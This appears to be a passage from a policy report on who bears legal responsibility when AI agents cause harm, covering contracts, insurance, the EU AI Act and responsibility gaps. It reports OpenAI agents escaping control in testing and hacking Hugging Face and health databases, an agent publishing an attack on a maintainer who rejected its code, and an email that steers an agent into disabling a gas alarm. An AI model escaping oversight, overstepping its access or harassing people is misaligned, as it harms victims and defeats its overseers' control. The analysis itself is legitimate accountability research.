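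Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially chose not to sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

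In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group also accused OpenAI of failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI said the case had no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

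California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, used a test environment with known flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on other targets, including foreign governments' health databases.

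Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. According to Xinhua, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

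Under AB 316, OpenAI can't easily defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it may still argue that nobody could have expected what they did. The emphasis on foreseeability matters because that argument would be very difficult to make if the state can prove previous escapes.

The case also shows the limits of putting every role in one company. OpenAI did not depend on a supplier's warnings or a customer's settings, and it had more control over its agents than any firm in the gas alarm case. According to the state, it still failed to act on what it knew.

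Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company misled. Even so, the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

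None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help the company either, since it excludes business data and OpenAI had not put these experimental models on the market. If the two companies can't settle, Hugging Face will probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the break-in.

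## How far can contracts shift responsibility?

Contracts can move most of the cost of an AI agent's failure from one firm to another, but they normally can't take away an injured tenant's right to compensation or free a firm from its legal safety duties. AI companies' standard terms mostly move the cost towards the customer. Construction and oil firms have bargained over similar risks for decades, and lawmakers and judges have limited what they may agree to.

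### The clauses that do the work

A warranty disclaimer withdraws promises about quality, often with the words "as is". A liability cap limits what one firm can recover from the other, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another firm's losses or legal claims, so a firm that gives one may have to pay for somebody else's mistake. Acceptable-use terms forbid certain uses, and a customer that breaks them may lose protection or owe an indemnity.

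Many AI contracts also make the customer responsible for reviewing output, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. A manager can read a chatbot's draft letter before posting it, but in the gas alarm case the detection was off before anyone at the property company could review the decision. For agents, the duty only makes sense if the agent waits for approval or someone can reverse its actions in time.

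### Fourteen documents for nine coding tools

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 public documents governing nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The tools included ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership; responsibility and liability; use of data; and delegation to automated systems. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

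The documents commonly give users the rights to whatever the tool produces, along with responsibility for whether it is correct and legal. GitHub, for example, makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover "actions" such as manipulating software, which users accept at their own risk. Treude observes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent does by itself.

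Providers differ more in how they handle legal claims. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's narrower indemnity covers unauthorised use, breaches of law or other people's rights, and content that users submit. JetBrains requires users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

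The sample is small and mixes consumer documents with business ones. The only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a service level agreement, and Treude gives no example from it, so the pattern is based on the other eight tools. Large customers may also negotiate better terms in private, but a small property company will probably get the standard ones.

### What business customers sign

Integrators normally buy models under business terms, which differ from the consumer terms in Treude's sample. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement.

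| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; services come "as is" | Services will match their documentation in all material respects |
| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
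| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules | Those related to its application, its content, or uses that break the agreement |

Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. The terms also exclude compensation for lost profits and lost data, so a direct customer that lost its database as PocketOS did might recover very little.

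Both companies' liability caps are mutual, but this is less fair than it looks because a customer is unlikely to cause its model developer a large loss, whereas a faulty model can cause the customer one. The software company Linear also made its caps mutual this year, having previously limited only its own liability, according to its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026).

Google Cloud describes its generative AI indemnities as protection against copyright claims over training data and output. An injured tenant's claim would fall outside that description. A customer might still expect Google to pay if an agent causes an accident, because Google Cloud's *Generative AI Indemnified Services* (2026) lists several services for building agents.

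The customer's indemnity, by contrast, could well apply to an accident. Under OpenAI's agreement, the integrator must cover third parties' claims related to its application, which would include the gas alarm agent, and the cap doesn't limit this indemnity. Anthropic's wording is narrower, but a developer using it could argue that the heating supplier's email was an "input" because the agent submitted it to the model. The integrator might then owe an indemnity for text written by a third party.

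OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agents take on their behalf. The terms let users decide what access and authority to give the agents, and require them to set appropriate limits and provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Holding users responsible is reasonable for choices they understand and control, but much harder to defend for a weakness in the model that only OpenAI could have found.

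Integrators then pass similar terms on to their customers. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, requires customers to accept the relevant terms of Google and Anthropic, and applies its own disclaimers and liability limits to its AI features. An operator may therefore have to follow rules set by developers it has never dealt with, while having only a limited claim against the integrator.

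### The gas alarm bill under different contracts

Suppose the property company pays the integrator 1,000 euros a month, and their contract caps the integrator's liability at 12 months' fees. The tenant still loses 500,000 euros, and a court still assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the integrator and 30% to the property company. The tenant can still claim the whole amount from any of the three. The table applies if all three can pay and the caps cover claims for contribution.

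| Contract terms | Firm the tenant sues | Developer pays | Integrator pays | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes the shares | Operator | 100,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Integrator owes the operator at most 12,000 | Operator | 100,000 | 12,000 | 388,000 |
| Same cap, and the integrator indemnifies the developer | Operator | 0 | 112,000 | 388,000 |
| Same cap, and the developer owes the integrator at most 20,000 | Integrator | 20,000 | 330,000 | 150,000 |

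In the second row, the property company pays the tenant 500,000 euros and recovers 100,000 from the developer, but only 12,000 from the integrator. The cap raises the company's final cost from 150,000 to 388,000 euros, which is nearly 78% of the loss, although the company bears 30% of the fault.

In the last row, the tenant sues the integrator instead. The integrator's cap does not bind the tenant, who never agreed to it, so the integrator has to pay in full and then seek contributions. The cap in its own contract with the developer now limits how much it can recover from the developer. If the property company had indemnified the integrator, the company would have to cover the integrator's 330,000 euros as well and would pay 480,000 in total.

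Whether a court enforces such a clause can depend on who suffered the harm. In the 1980s, the English Court of Appeal decided two cases about almost identical clauses that made the hirer of a machine and its driver responsible for the driver's negligence. In *Phillips Products v Hyland*, the driver had damaged the hirer's own building, and the court found the clause unreasonable and refused to enforce it. In *Thompson v T Lohan*, the driver's negligence had killed a man. His widow could recover compensation whatever the contract said, so the court let the machine's owner pass the cost to the hirer.

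### Duties that stay where the law puts them

Under Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, nobody can transfer a safety duty to another person, and any contract term that tries to exclude, limit or transfer one is void. A builder can pay a scaffolding firm to put up guardrails and agree that the firm will cover the cost of an accident. The builder must still take the precautions within its own influence and control, and an inspector can act against a builder that doesn't. Some states, including New South Wales, also prohibit insurance against fines for breaking the Act, because a firm that can pass on its fines has less reason to avoid them.

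Many American states also restrict the use of contracts to shift financial liability. Their anti-indemnity laws void promises in construction contracts to cover another party for that party's own negligence. Some states void the promise only if that party was solely to blame, while others also void it for partial fault. Louisiana has a similar law for oilfield contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012) in the Deepwater Horizon litigation, legislators there believed that oil companies had more bargaining power than their contractors.

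If a strict version of these laws applied to AI agents, the property company's promise to indemnify the integrator would be void to the extent that the integrator was at fault. But the laws were written for particular industries and don't generally cover software contracts. They may also allow liability caps, and in the gas alarm case a cap alone shifts 238,000 euros onto the property company.

### Deepwater Horizon

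On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. BP operated the well, Transocean supplied the rig and most of its crew, and Halliburton cemented the well.

Under its contract with BP, Transocean took responsibility for pollution from its own fuels and other fluids that began at or above the water's surface. BP took responsibility for all other pollution, including oil from the well, even if Transocean's negligence had caused the spill. Transocean asked the court to enforce BP's promise, and BP argued that the promise should not cover gross negligence or penalties.

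In January 2012, Judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had to cover other people's compensation claims against Transocean for oil from the well in the Gulf oil spill, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. BP did not have to cover punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. Five days later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana reached the same result for Halliburton, adding that fraud could void an indemnity. Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs to Transocean* (2012) reported that BP might have to bear the claims of people such as fishermen and hoteliers alone.

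Barbier distinguished an indemnity from a release, in which a party gives up its own claim. A release for gross negligence is invalid because the injured party may get nothing, whereas an indemnity only changes who pays. He also noted that the companies had roughly equal bargaining power and that each had accepted some risks, so Transocean still had reasons to be careful.

Penalties are different because a court sets them to punish and deter a particular offender, taking account of its conduct and finances. If BP had to pay Transocean's penalty, Transocean would escape the punishment, and the amount might not fit BP's conduct or finances. In 2013 Transocean agreed to pay $1 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, and it could not use the indemnity to pass this cost on to BP.

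In September 2014, after a trial, Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent, but held that BP's indemnities to them were still valid. Based on fault alone, Transocean would have paid $30 and Halliburton $3 of every $100 in compensation for the spill, but the contracts required BP to pay all of it.

The principle behind these results is that firms can often shift the cost of liability by contract, but not the legal duty itself. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 contains this principle. It allows firms to indemnify each other, but no agreement can transfer liability away from the firm that the Act makes responsible.

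A construction firm that has shifted the cost of an accident to someone else still has to satisfy an inspector. Integrators of ordinary AI agents often have no inspector to satisfy, because most of the EU's duties for integrators haven't started and many agents may never count as high-risk. Potential liability is therefore a larger part of an integrator's reason to be careful, and a contract can remove much of that liability.

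### When should the law leave the bargain alone?

Firms usually know their own costs better than legislators do. A developer that charges a small integrator 20,000 euros a year can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for every building where the integrator's customers use the agent. If the law banned liability caps, the developer would refuse risky customers or raise its prices, and higher prices would make operators with safe, simple uses help pay for riskier ones. A cap also lets a customer with good insurance accept more risk in return for a lower price.

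Clear contracts can improve safety. Oil companies often agree that each will pay for injuries to its own workers, whoever was at fault. In a 2010 article that Barbier cited, Christopher Evans argued that these agreements give every firm a reason to make the workplace safe and let firms cooperate without worrying that writing a safety rule will increase their share of the blame.

The gas alarm figures show when a bargain can work. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the accident, the integrator can halve it by spending 3,000 euros on a separate permission for alarms, and the shares of any loss stay the same. Without a cap, the integrator would save 12,500 euros in expected liability, so the change is worth making. With the cap, it would save only 600 euros and would not make the change.

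But the property company now bears 388,000 euros of any loss, so the separate permission is worth 19,400 euros to it. It could offer the integrator 3,000 euros to make the change. If both firms understood the danger, the accident would become less likely despite the cap.

That bargain never happens if the property company doesn't know that the permission covers gas alarms or that an email can steer the agent. It will see the lower price and may not notice what it gave up. Anthropic and OpenAI warn in general terms that output may be wrong, but a customer can't price a particular risk from that. Treude also points out that the important terms are in long legal documents and rarely appear in the product, where the person choosing an agent's settings might see them.

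Bargaining power matters too. BP and Transocean were large, experienced companies that negotiated over a hazardous project. A property company with a few buildings accepts standard terms online, and even a well-informed manager may be unable to change them. Anthropic can normally change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. A customer that disagrees can leave, but it may already have built its product around the model. IMDA's discussion paper describes contracts as an efficient way to allocate risk in advance, but warns that weaker parties could end up with most of it. Competition between developers may help, though it has not stopped the two largest from using the same 12-month cap.

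The tenant had no say in the contract, and the firms may agree on a cheap arrangement because part of the harm falls on someone outside it. A payment after the accident can't undo a serious injury. The contract may also leave most of the cost with the firm least able to pay it. If the property company goes bankrupt, joint liability protects the tenant only if another firm at fault has enough money.

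These arguments justify different limits for different contracts. A large bank and a model developer can probably decide for themselves who should pay for lost business data. The case for letting a supplier use a standard-form contract to avoid paying for injuries is much weaker when the supplier could have prevented them cheaply and its customer could not foresee them.

### The written agreements required by the AI Act

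Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools, services, components or processes that go into it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

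If the maintenance agent counted as high-risk, the integrator would need such an agreement with the tool supplier. The agreement could require the supplier to mark devices that protect life and to report changes to the connector. Either requirement would do more to prevent the accident than a promise to pay afterwards.

The rule has a large gap because it covers the integrator's dealings with its suppliers but not with the operator. In the gas alarm case, the property company, not the integrator, knew which devices were alarms. The integrator could ask for a list in its contract, but Article 25(4) wouldn't require it to. The requirement also covers only high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between firms, and that disclosure by providers is not enough to deal with fragmented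 responsibility.

An agreement of this kind does not decide who holds the duties in the Act, so an integrator can't make its tool supplier the provider by contract. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the integrator also can't avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer that its own advertising contradicts.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But the manufacturer can agree in advance to bear the cost itself rather than seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. This agreement doesn't reduce the amount the injured person can claim.

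### What insurers cover

Insurance can make a one-sided contract bearable, provided the policy covers AI. A traditional liability policy might cover the tenant's injury even if it doesn't mention software. In January 2026, Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two similar property companies could have very different cover for the same accident.

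Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses and legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy may still exclude physical injury or have a limit well below the possible loss, so an operator has to compare it with its general policy and its contract with the integrator.

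The property company would be worst off if its contract had a 12,000 euro cap and its insurance had an AI exclusion. It would have to pay 388,000 euros itself, and might learn of both clauses only after the accident.

An insurer can also ask questions that the firms neglected. Before setting a price, it could require a list of every device the agent controls and proof that the approval step is on. It could charge less if the integrator separates alarms from radiators, which would give the property company a reason to ask for that change. But insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the risk of agents, and an insurer that can't tell a safe agent from a dangerous one may charge the same price for both or refuse to cover either.

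## Who is responsible when nobody has been appointed?

Firms often start work before anyone has decided who will coordinate safety. Some forget, some avoid the appointment to save money, and some discover after an accident that each thought another firm had the job. A default assignment is a rule that determines who holds the duty in these situations. It also affects whether firms appoint anyone, because whoever would hold the duty by default has the strongest reason to find someone better suited.

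Suppose the law required a safety coordinator for the property company's maintenance agent. A specialist would charge 4,000 euros, while using the company's own staff would take 10,000 euros' worth of their time. If nobody holds the duty by default, the company saves 4,000 euros by appointing no one, but if the company holds it, hiring the specialist is 6,000 euros cheaper than using its own staff. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called the second kind of default a "penalty default", meaning a rule that a party dislikes enough to replace it with an explicit agreement. It works here only if ignoring the duty would cost the company more than 4,000 euros.

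### Britain's default for businesses

Regulation 5 of the UK Government's 2015 construction regulations applies when a project has more than one contractor, or when the client could reasonably foresee more than one. The client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing, as soon as practicable and before construction begins. A commercial client that leaves either role empty must perform that role's duties itself.

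Most clients know little about construction, but they control the money and the appointments. They can therefore hire someone with the necessary skills, whereas a roofing subcontractor can't make the client pay for a coordinator.

Sometimes it isn't clear who the client is, for example when a landlord and a shop chain both pay to refit a building. HSE looks at who decides what to build, who commissions and initiates the work, who heads the chain of contracts and who appoints the other firms. If doubt remains, the possible clients should agree which one or more of them will take the role. If they don't, all of them may have the client's duties, so each has a reason to settle the question early. Those who give up the role must still cooperate and hand over relevant information.

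The rule has little effect on clients who have never heard of it, and the 2010 survey of construction clients suggests there were many such clients under the previous regulations.

### Britain's default for householders

Someone who has a kitchen extended is also a client, but Regulation 7 moves most of the client's duties to the professionals:

- If there is one contractor, that contractor takes them on.
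- If there are several, the principal contractor does.
- The principal designer takes them on instead if it has agreed to this in writing.
- If the householder appointed nobody, the designer in control of the design phase becomes the principal designer, and the contractor in control of the building work becomes the principal contractor.

Householders need no skill in managing construction, according to HSE's *Are you a domestic client?*. They should ask the people they hire about safety and their track record, and can then rely on them. BALI's *Domestic client*, guidance from a trade body for landscapers, adds that nobody expects householders to know the regulations. A penalty default would be pointless here, because it can't motivate people who don't know it exists. The transfer also adds little work for a sole contractor, who should have to do little more than normal to manage safety, according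 to HSE's *Domestic clients*.

The written agreement prevents a different misunderstanding, in which the builder assumes that the architect is looking after safety, though the architect may have drawn the plans and never seen the house again. Without a written agreement, the client's duties go automatically to the principal contractor, so the builder can't rely on that assumption.

"In control" can still be hard to apply. If a householder hires a builder, an electrician and a plumber separately and schedules their work, perhaps none of the three is in control of it. A business client that managed the trades this way would count as a contractor, but the regulations' definition excludes householders.

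### How a firm becomes the provider under Article 25

The EU's AI Act also has default rules, but they depend mainly on what a firm does to a system. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things. The first is putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently. The second is substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The third is changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

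A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to choose existing staff for promotion, feeding in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider. It is much less clear whether the retailer would become the provider if the department only adjusted the scoring weights through a menu the supplier built.

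Responsibility depends partly on the supplier, which decides how many later changes its original assessment will cover. A broad assessment costs more at the start but lets customers adjust the system without taking over the provider's duties. To avoid this expense, a supplier can assess only a narrow use and leave its customers responsible for anything beyond it.

Repurposing requires no technical change. A company that connects to a general-purpose assistant and uses it, with a detailed prompt, to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if the company gives the assistant to all its staff, someone in personnel might start summarising CVs with it, and a colleague might then ask it to compare candidates. Nobody would have decided to create a recruitment system, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company would have become a provider.

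He warns that a low threshold would cover many ordinary users. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the project or gave it input, and software suppliers and their customers would both benefit from a high threshold. The problem is still real, because a firm can't prepare for duties it doesn't know it has acquired.

### What the original provider must hand over

Once another firm becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate closely with its successor. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, this means disclosing known failures, giving technical access for testing, and supplying enough documentation to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations.

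In March, Parliament's officials provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duty to developers of general-purpose models, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). But in the adopted text, the duty still falls on whoever first supplied the system, and the amendment adds models only to the separate rule on written agreements with suppliers.

Information also flows mostly in one direction. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a firm that modifies a system to inform the original provider. The original provider might therefore learn of a dangerous new use only when something goes wrong, too late to warn that firm about a known failure.

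Like the other high-risk duties, Article 25 has not taken effect yet.

### Does the exception burden the wrong firm?

The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. In the European Commission's earlier text, this exception referred only to handing over documentation. The amended wording also mentions cooperation, which makes it harder to argue that the provider still owes other help.

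Suppose a small recruitment firm adapts a general-purpose AI agent to rank job applicants, although the agent's terms of use forbid it. The firm must then manage the system's risks, document how it works and have it assessed, without the original provider's test results. A British construction client that has to act as principal designer can hire one instead. The firm could hire a consultant, but the consultant wouldn't have the provider's test results either and would have to repeat the tests from outside.

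There is a good argument against requiring the provider to help. The agency chose to ignore a clear prohibition, and could have bought a system meant for recruitment. If a provider had to help everyone who broke its terms, it would gain little by forbidding dangerous uses. It might also have to give strangers access to valuable technical secrets for a use it never wanted to profit from.

The exception is therefore fair to a firm that deliberately repurposes a system, but much harsher on one whose staff gradually begin using it for a high-risk purpose, or whose agent does so by itself while pursuing a broader task. Schnurr considers the repurposing rule poorly suited to such agents because it depends on a decision that no one made. In these cases, the exception can leave the duties with the party that knows least about the system.

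The exception doesn't protect a provider whose other materials contradict its disclaimer. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the system can then count as high-risk from the start, which would leave the original provider with the full duties. It remains unsettled where a prohibition must appear and whether the provider must also enforce it technically.

A narrower exception would solve much of the problem. It would let the original provider refuse technical access for a forbidden use but still require it to disclose known failures. The provider has already listed those failures for its other customers, so sending one more copy would take almost no effort.

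### Consumers, open models and hobbyists

A consumer who runs a personal agent resembles a householder under British construction law. The AI Act sensibly exempts private users from a deployer's duties but, unlike that law, does not pass the duties to anyone else. If a personal agent can unlock the front door, for example, no professional has to check who can send it instructions. A rule like Regulation 7 would make the firm that supplied the agent responsible for that check.

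Responsibility is easier to assign when a firm builds its own agent from an openly released model. Under the Act, a firm that puts a system into service for its own use can be both the provider and the deployer. If the property company had downloaded a model and connected it to the alarms itself, it would have held the duties of both roles, provided the agent was high-risk. That is reasonable, because it would have chosen every part and could have hired an expert. If it had also retrained the model heavily, it might have become a model provider. Schnurr explains that purely internal use should normally avoid this, unless the model is essential to a service for others, affects people's rights or poses systemic risk. A model that arranges repairs for tenants might fall under the first exception.

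Hobbyists who publish agent software for free mostly fall outside both laws. The Act covers free products only if someone supplies them in the course of a commercial activity, so it applies to a company that gives software away to attract customers but probably not to a student who shares a weekend project. British construction law similarly defines a "designer" as someone who prepares designs in the course of a business.

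Duties on hobbyists would probably stop many of them from publishing, and most of their software does no harm. But their choices can matter a great deal. Shapira and colleagues ran their test agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the user's choice to email, files and other tools. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can by default reach all local files, passwords and services. If a hobbyist publishes software with settings like these and a consumer installs it, neither has a safety duty under the Act, and the model developer may not know about either of them.

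### An operator nobody could find

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. A post on the agent's blog then attacked Shambaugh's character, accusing him of prejudice and speculating about his motives. Shambaugh described the incident in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and at first nobody knew who operated it.

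Someone later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, claimed to be the operator and denied having ordered the attack. This person said they had supervised the agent very little and had switched between several companies' models, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Outsiders had no reliable way to check the denial, and a person could have written the post and blamed the software.

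Article 25 would not have helped even if everyone had known the operator's name, because contributing code and writing blog posts are not high-risk uses. British construction law offers little guidance either. An inspector can go to a building site and ask who is paying, but an agent can act through accounts opened under invented names.

Even a known owner can dispute an instruction. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, agents were vulnerable to people who impersonated the agents' owners, so an owner might truthfully deny sending an instruction that the agent's records attribute to them.

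The firms that host an agent or sell it access to a model are better placed to identify its operator because they often have payment details. The law could require them to keep reliable customer records, or to take responsibility for the agent themselves if they can't name a customer. Anonymous users, including people with good reasons to hide from their governments, would lose some privacy. The rule wouldn't cover an open model running on someone's own computer.

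### Three possible defaults

Lawmakers could give an unassigned duty to the last party that modified the agent, the party in control when the harm happened, or the party best able to insure against it.

| Accident | Last party to modify | Party in control at the time | Party best able to insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas alarm | Property company, if it changed the settings last | Property company | Probably the model developer |
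| Consumer's agent, built on a hobbyist's free software, does damage | Probably the consumer | Consumer | Probably the model developer |
| Agent with an unidentified operator | Unknown | Unknown | Model developer, if anyone can tell which model it used |

The first default discourages careless repurposing, and good logs would make it easy to apply. But it also discourages repairs. If the property company noticed that one permission covered both radiators and alarms, it might leave the permission as it was, because splitting it would make the company responsible for the whole agent. A supplier could also deliver an unfinished product and let the customer make the last change. It is harder to tell who last modified an agent if it can rewrite its own instructions, as those of Shapira and colleagues could.

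This default can also miss the cause of a failure. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses those estimates to decide when to warn staff about a patient. An update makes the first system more accurate. Nobody has modified the second, but it now receives estimates unlike those its supplier tested it with, and its warnings may get worse.

Making whoever controls an agent responsible by default encourages that party to limit the agent's permissions, watch it and keep a working way to stop it. But firms may give up control to escape the duty. An integrator might remove its own emergency stop, or an operator might leave an agent unattended and argue that nobody was controlling it. The law can prevent some of this by counting the power to set limits or stop the agent as control, whether or not the firm used it. American inspectors already look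 beyond contracts in a similar way when they decide who controls a building site.

The third default is the most likely to assign responsibility to someone who can pay. An insurer could also require precautions before covering the agent. But the best-insured party may have no control over the agent's permissions, and the operator who controls them would have less reason to be careful. Developers would probably raise prices for everyone or stop releasing open models, because they can't see how people use open models or charge those users for the risk.

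Teichmann bases the allocation of duties on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles can point to different firms, so a default has to put one of them first. Control is the best choice for a duty to prevent accidents, because a firm without control can't switch on an approval step, however much money it has. Ability to insure is a better basis for compensation, especially when the party in control is a consumer with few savings or a person nobody can find.

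## Can an agent cause harm for which no one is responsible?

An AI agent can injure someone even when its developer, integrator and operator have all acted reasonably. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it would be unfair to hold any person or organisation responsible for a harm. Such gaps exist in the sense that sometimes nobody deserves blame. But somebody can still be required to explain the accident, prevent another and pay compensation, which narrows the gap. Two other problems are probably more common with AI agents. Responsibility can be spread so thinly across firms that nobody acts on it, or all the blame can fall on the person closest to the machine.

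### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the best-known case for such gaps in 2004. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine behaves, so the operator answers for what it does in normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
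3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it works, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do. Nobody can simply read what a neural network has learned, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.
4. The operator often can't control the machine either, because it acts too quickly or has information the operator lacks.
5. Since neither had enough control, it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

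In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents never asked it to. Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control are too complicated for simpler programs. He concludes that society must deal with the responsibility gap.

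Most of today's agents run on models that don't retrain themselves as they work, although some agents keep memories and can rewrite their own instructions. That difference doesn't defeat the argument, because nobody can reliably predict a particular action of a current agent either.

The argument about control is weaker. Nobody controlled the gallop, but Sony could have limited the dog's speed, and the parents could have kept it away from the child. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as one subject, which makes the gap look wider because strict liability doesn't depend on blame.

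### Choosing to use something unpredictable

A common reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for putting an unpredictable machine to work, even if they can't predict what it will do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) applies this idea to American negligence law. Developers often choose performance over predictability and deliberately give up direct control, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting surprises as a defence.

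Abungu imagines a home agent that turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer might argue that it owed the resident no duty because nobody could have foreseen this chain of events. Abungu wants courts to treat physical injury by autonomous agents as a foreseeable category of harm when deciding whether a duty exists, and to leave the tests for carelessness and causation unchanged.

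Abungu probably overstates how much choice developers have, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose actions are all predictable. But developers do choose whether to release a model, and integrators and operators choose what to connect it to.

The legal scholar Henry Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, makes a similar point about companion chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves. Nobody could have predicted the exact words, but emotional dependence was easy to foresee, because some companies marketed these chatbots to people with mental illness or made them available to children, and offered personas such as a "possessive girlfriend".

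Fraser and Suzor develop the theory in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). They treat a hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system can do, where people use it and how the organisations around it work. In the gas alarm case, the hazard was an agent that accepted emails from outsiders and could turn off an alarm. The hazard existed before anyone wrote the email, and the integrator and the property company could each have removed it.

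A firm can still avoid foreseeing a danger by not looking for it. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. Courts can weaken ignorance as an excuse by asking what a firm should have discovered. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer's failure to test its system rigorously against attacks as strong evidence of carelessness.

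This reply works well when firms are careless, but less well when the decision to use the agent was reasonable. Suppose three firms test an agent thoroughly, limit its permissions and keep a working emergency stop, and it still injures someone in a way that no sensible test would have revealed. The firms are responsible for taking the risk, but if the risk was worth taking, they did nothing wrong.

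Ordinary technology also causes accidents that are nobody's fault, such as when a well-maintained tyre bursts. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Without these arrangements, the victim may bear the loss, but that is a problem of compensation and does not show that somebody has escaped deserved blame.

### Answering without blame

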